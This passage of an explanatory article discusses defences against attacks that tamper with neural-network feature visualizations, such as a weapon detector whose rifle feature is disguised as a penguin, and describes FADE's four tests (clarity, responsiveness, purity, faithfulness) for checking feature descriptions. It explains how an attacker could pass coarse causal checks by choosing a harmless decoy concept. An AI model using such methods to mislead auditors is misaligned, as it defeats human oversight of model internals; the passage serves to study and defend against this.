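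An attacker might also manipulate the list of photographs, which is why Bareeva's team called this check unreliable in the July 2024 version of their paper. *Adversarial Attacks on the Interpretation of Neuron Activation Maximization* (Nanfack, Fulleringer and colleagues, 2023) had shown that fine-tuning can change which photographs activate a neuron most.

The published paper recommends the check anyway. This seems reasonable, because the check makes the attacker's job harder. To hide the rifle feature from an auditor who looks at 100 photographs, the attacker would have to push most of the rifles off the list without changing the detector's decisions. The auditor may also use photographs the attacker has never seen.

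An attack that planted a chosen picture and also changed the top photographs to match would defeat this defence, but it is unclear how much harder that would be than the original attack. ProxPulse changed both the synthetic images and the top photographs but couldn't plant the Dalmatian. No independent group appears to have tested the defence yet against either a combined attack or the original one.

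### Testing the explanation as a hypothesis

An auditor can also test whether the feature responds to what the visualization shows, such as a penguin. Language model researchers face a similar problem, because they often have an AI system write a short description of each feature and then need to check whether it is right.

Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, propose four tests for such descriptions. Most of the team work at the Fraunhofer Heinrich Hertz Institute, like several of the people behind Gradient Slingshots, and Sebastian Lapuschkin is an author of both papers. The tests are as follows:

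- **Clarity:** A language model writes texts that fit the description. These should activate the feature more strongly than random texts do.
- **Responsiveness:** A language model rates whether real texts contain the described concept. Those that clearly do should activate the feature more strongly than those that don't.
- **Purity:** The texts that activate the feature most should contain the concept and not something else.
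- **Faithfulness:** The researchers turn the feature up or down inside the model and see whether the concept appears more often in what the model writes.

The score for clarity and responsiveness is |2 × AUROC − 1|, which is 0 at chance and 1 when the feature separates the two groups perfectly. Because of the absolute value, features that respond to a concept by becoming less active also score above 0.

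The researchers measure purity with average precision. They rank the texts from strongest to weakest activation. At each text that contains the concept, they calculate the share of texts up to that point that contain it, and then they average those shares.

Faithfulness is (R_max − R₀)/(1 − R₀), or 0 if that is negative. R₀ is the share of outputs containing the concept when the feature is switched off, and R_max is the highest share at any other setting. If the concept appears in 10% of outputs with the feature off and 55% at the best setting, faithfulness is 0.5.

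The tests can give conflicting results, which helps show what is wrong with a description. In one example, a feature responds to the expression "under someone's belt" but is described as "belt". Responsiveness and purity are high, but clarity is low, because most sentences about belts don't activate the feature.

Puri and colleagues also examined descriptions of features in Meta's language model Llama 3.1. The system that wrote them had been trained to do well on a single measure, how accurately another model could predict a feature's activations from its description. Many descriptions that scored high on this measure had low purity. The top 10% were only marginally better than a random sample on clarity and responsiveness, and worse on purity. Descriptions based on the texts that activated each feature most did slightly worse on clarity but much better on responsiveness and purity.

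FADE's experiments cover only language models, but its tests can be applied to the altered weapon detector using numbers Bareeva's team reported. On FADE's responsiveness scale, the feature's AUROC of 0.62 for penguins becomes 0.24, while rifles still score 1.00. Purity for "penguin" would be close to zero, since none of the top 100 photographs showed a penguin. These results would have made the penguin explanation look very doubtful.

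This approach also eases the data problem. An auditor has no particular reason to collect the photographs of rifles needed to discover that the feature detects rifles. But because the false visualization shows penguins, they know to test the feature on photographs of penguins and of other things, which is enough to find out that it doesn't detect penguins.

The faithfulness test would be less useful here. The rifle feature pushes the detector towards "non-weapon", as a real penguin feature should, so turning it up or down would give the result that the false explanation predicts. An attacker can pass such a coarse causal test by choosing a harmless target that would be expected to affect the output in the same way as the real feature.

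A low score wouldn't prove tampering either. Puri's team found that scores varied widely among features in ordinary language models, partly because the descriptions were poor and partly because some features are hard to interpret.
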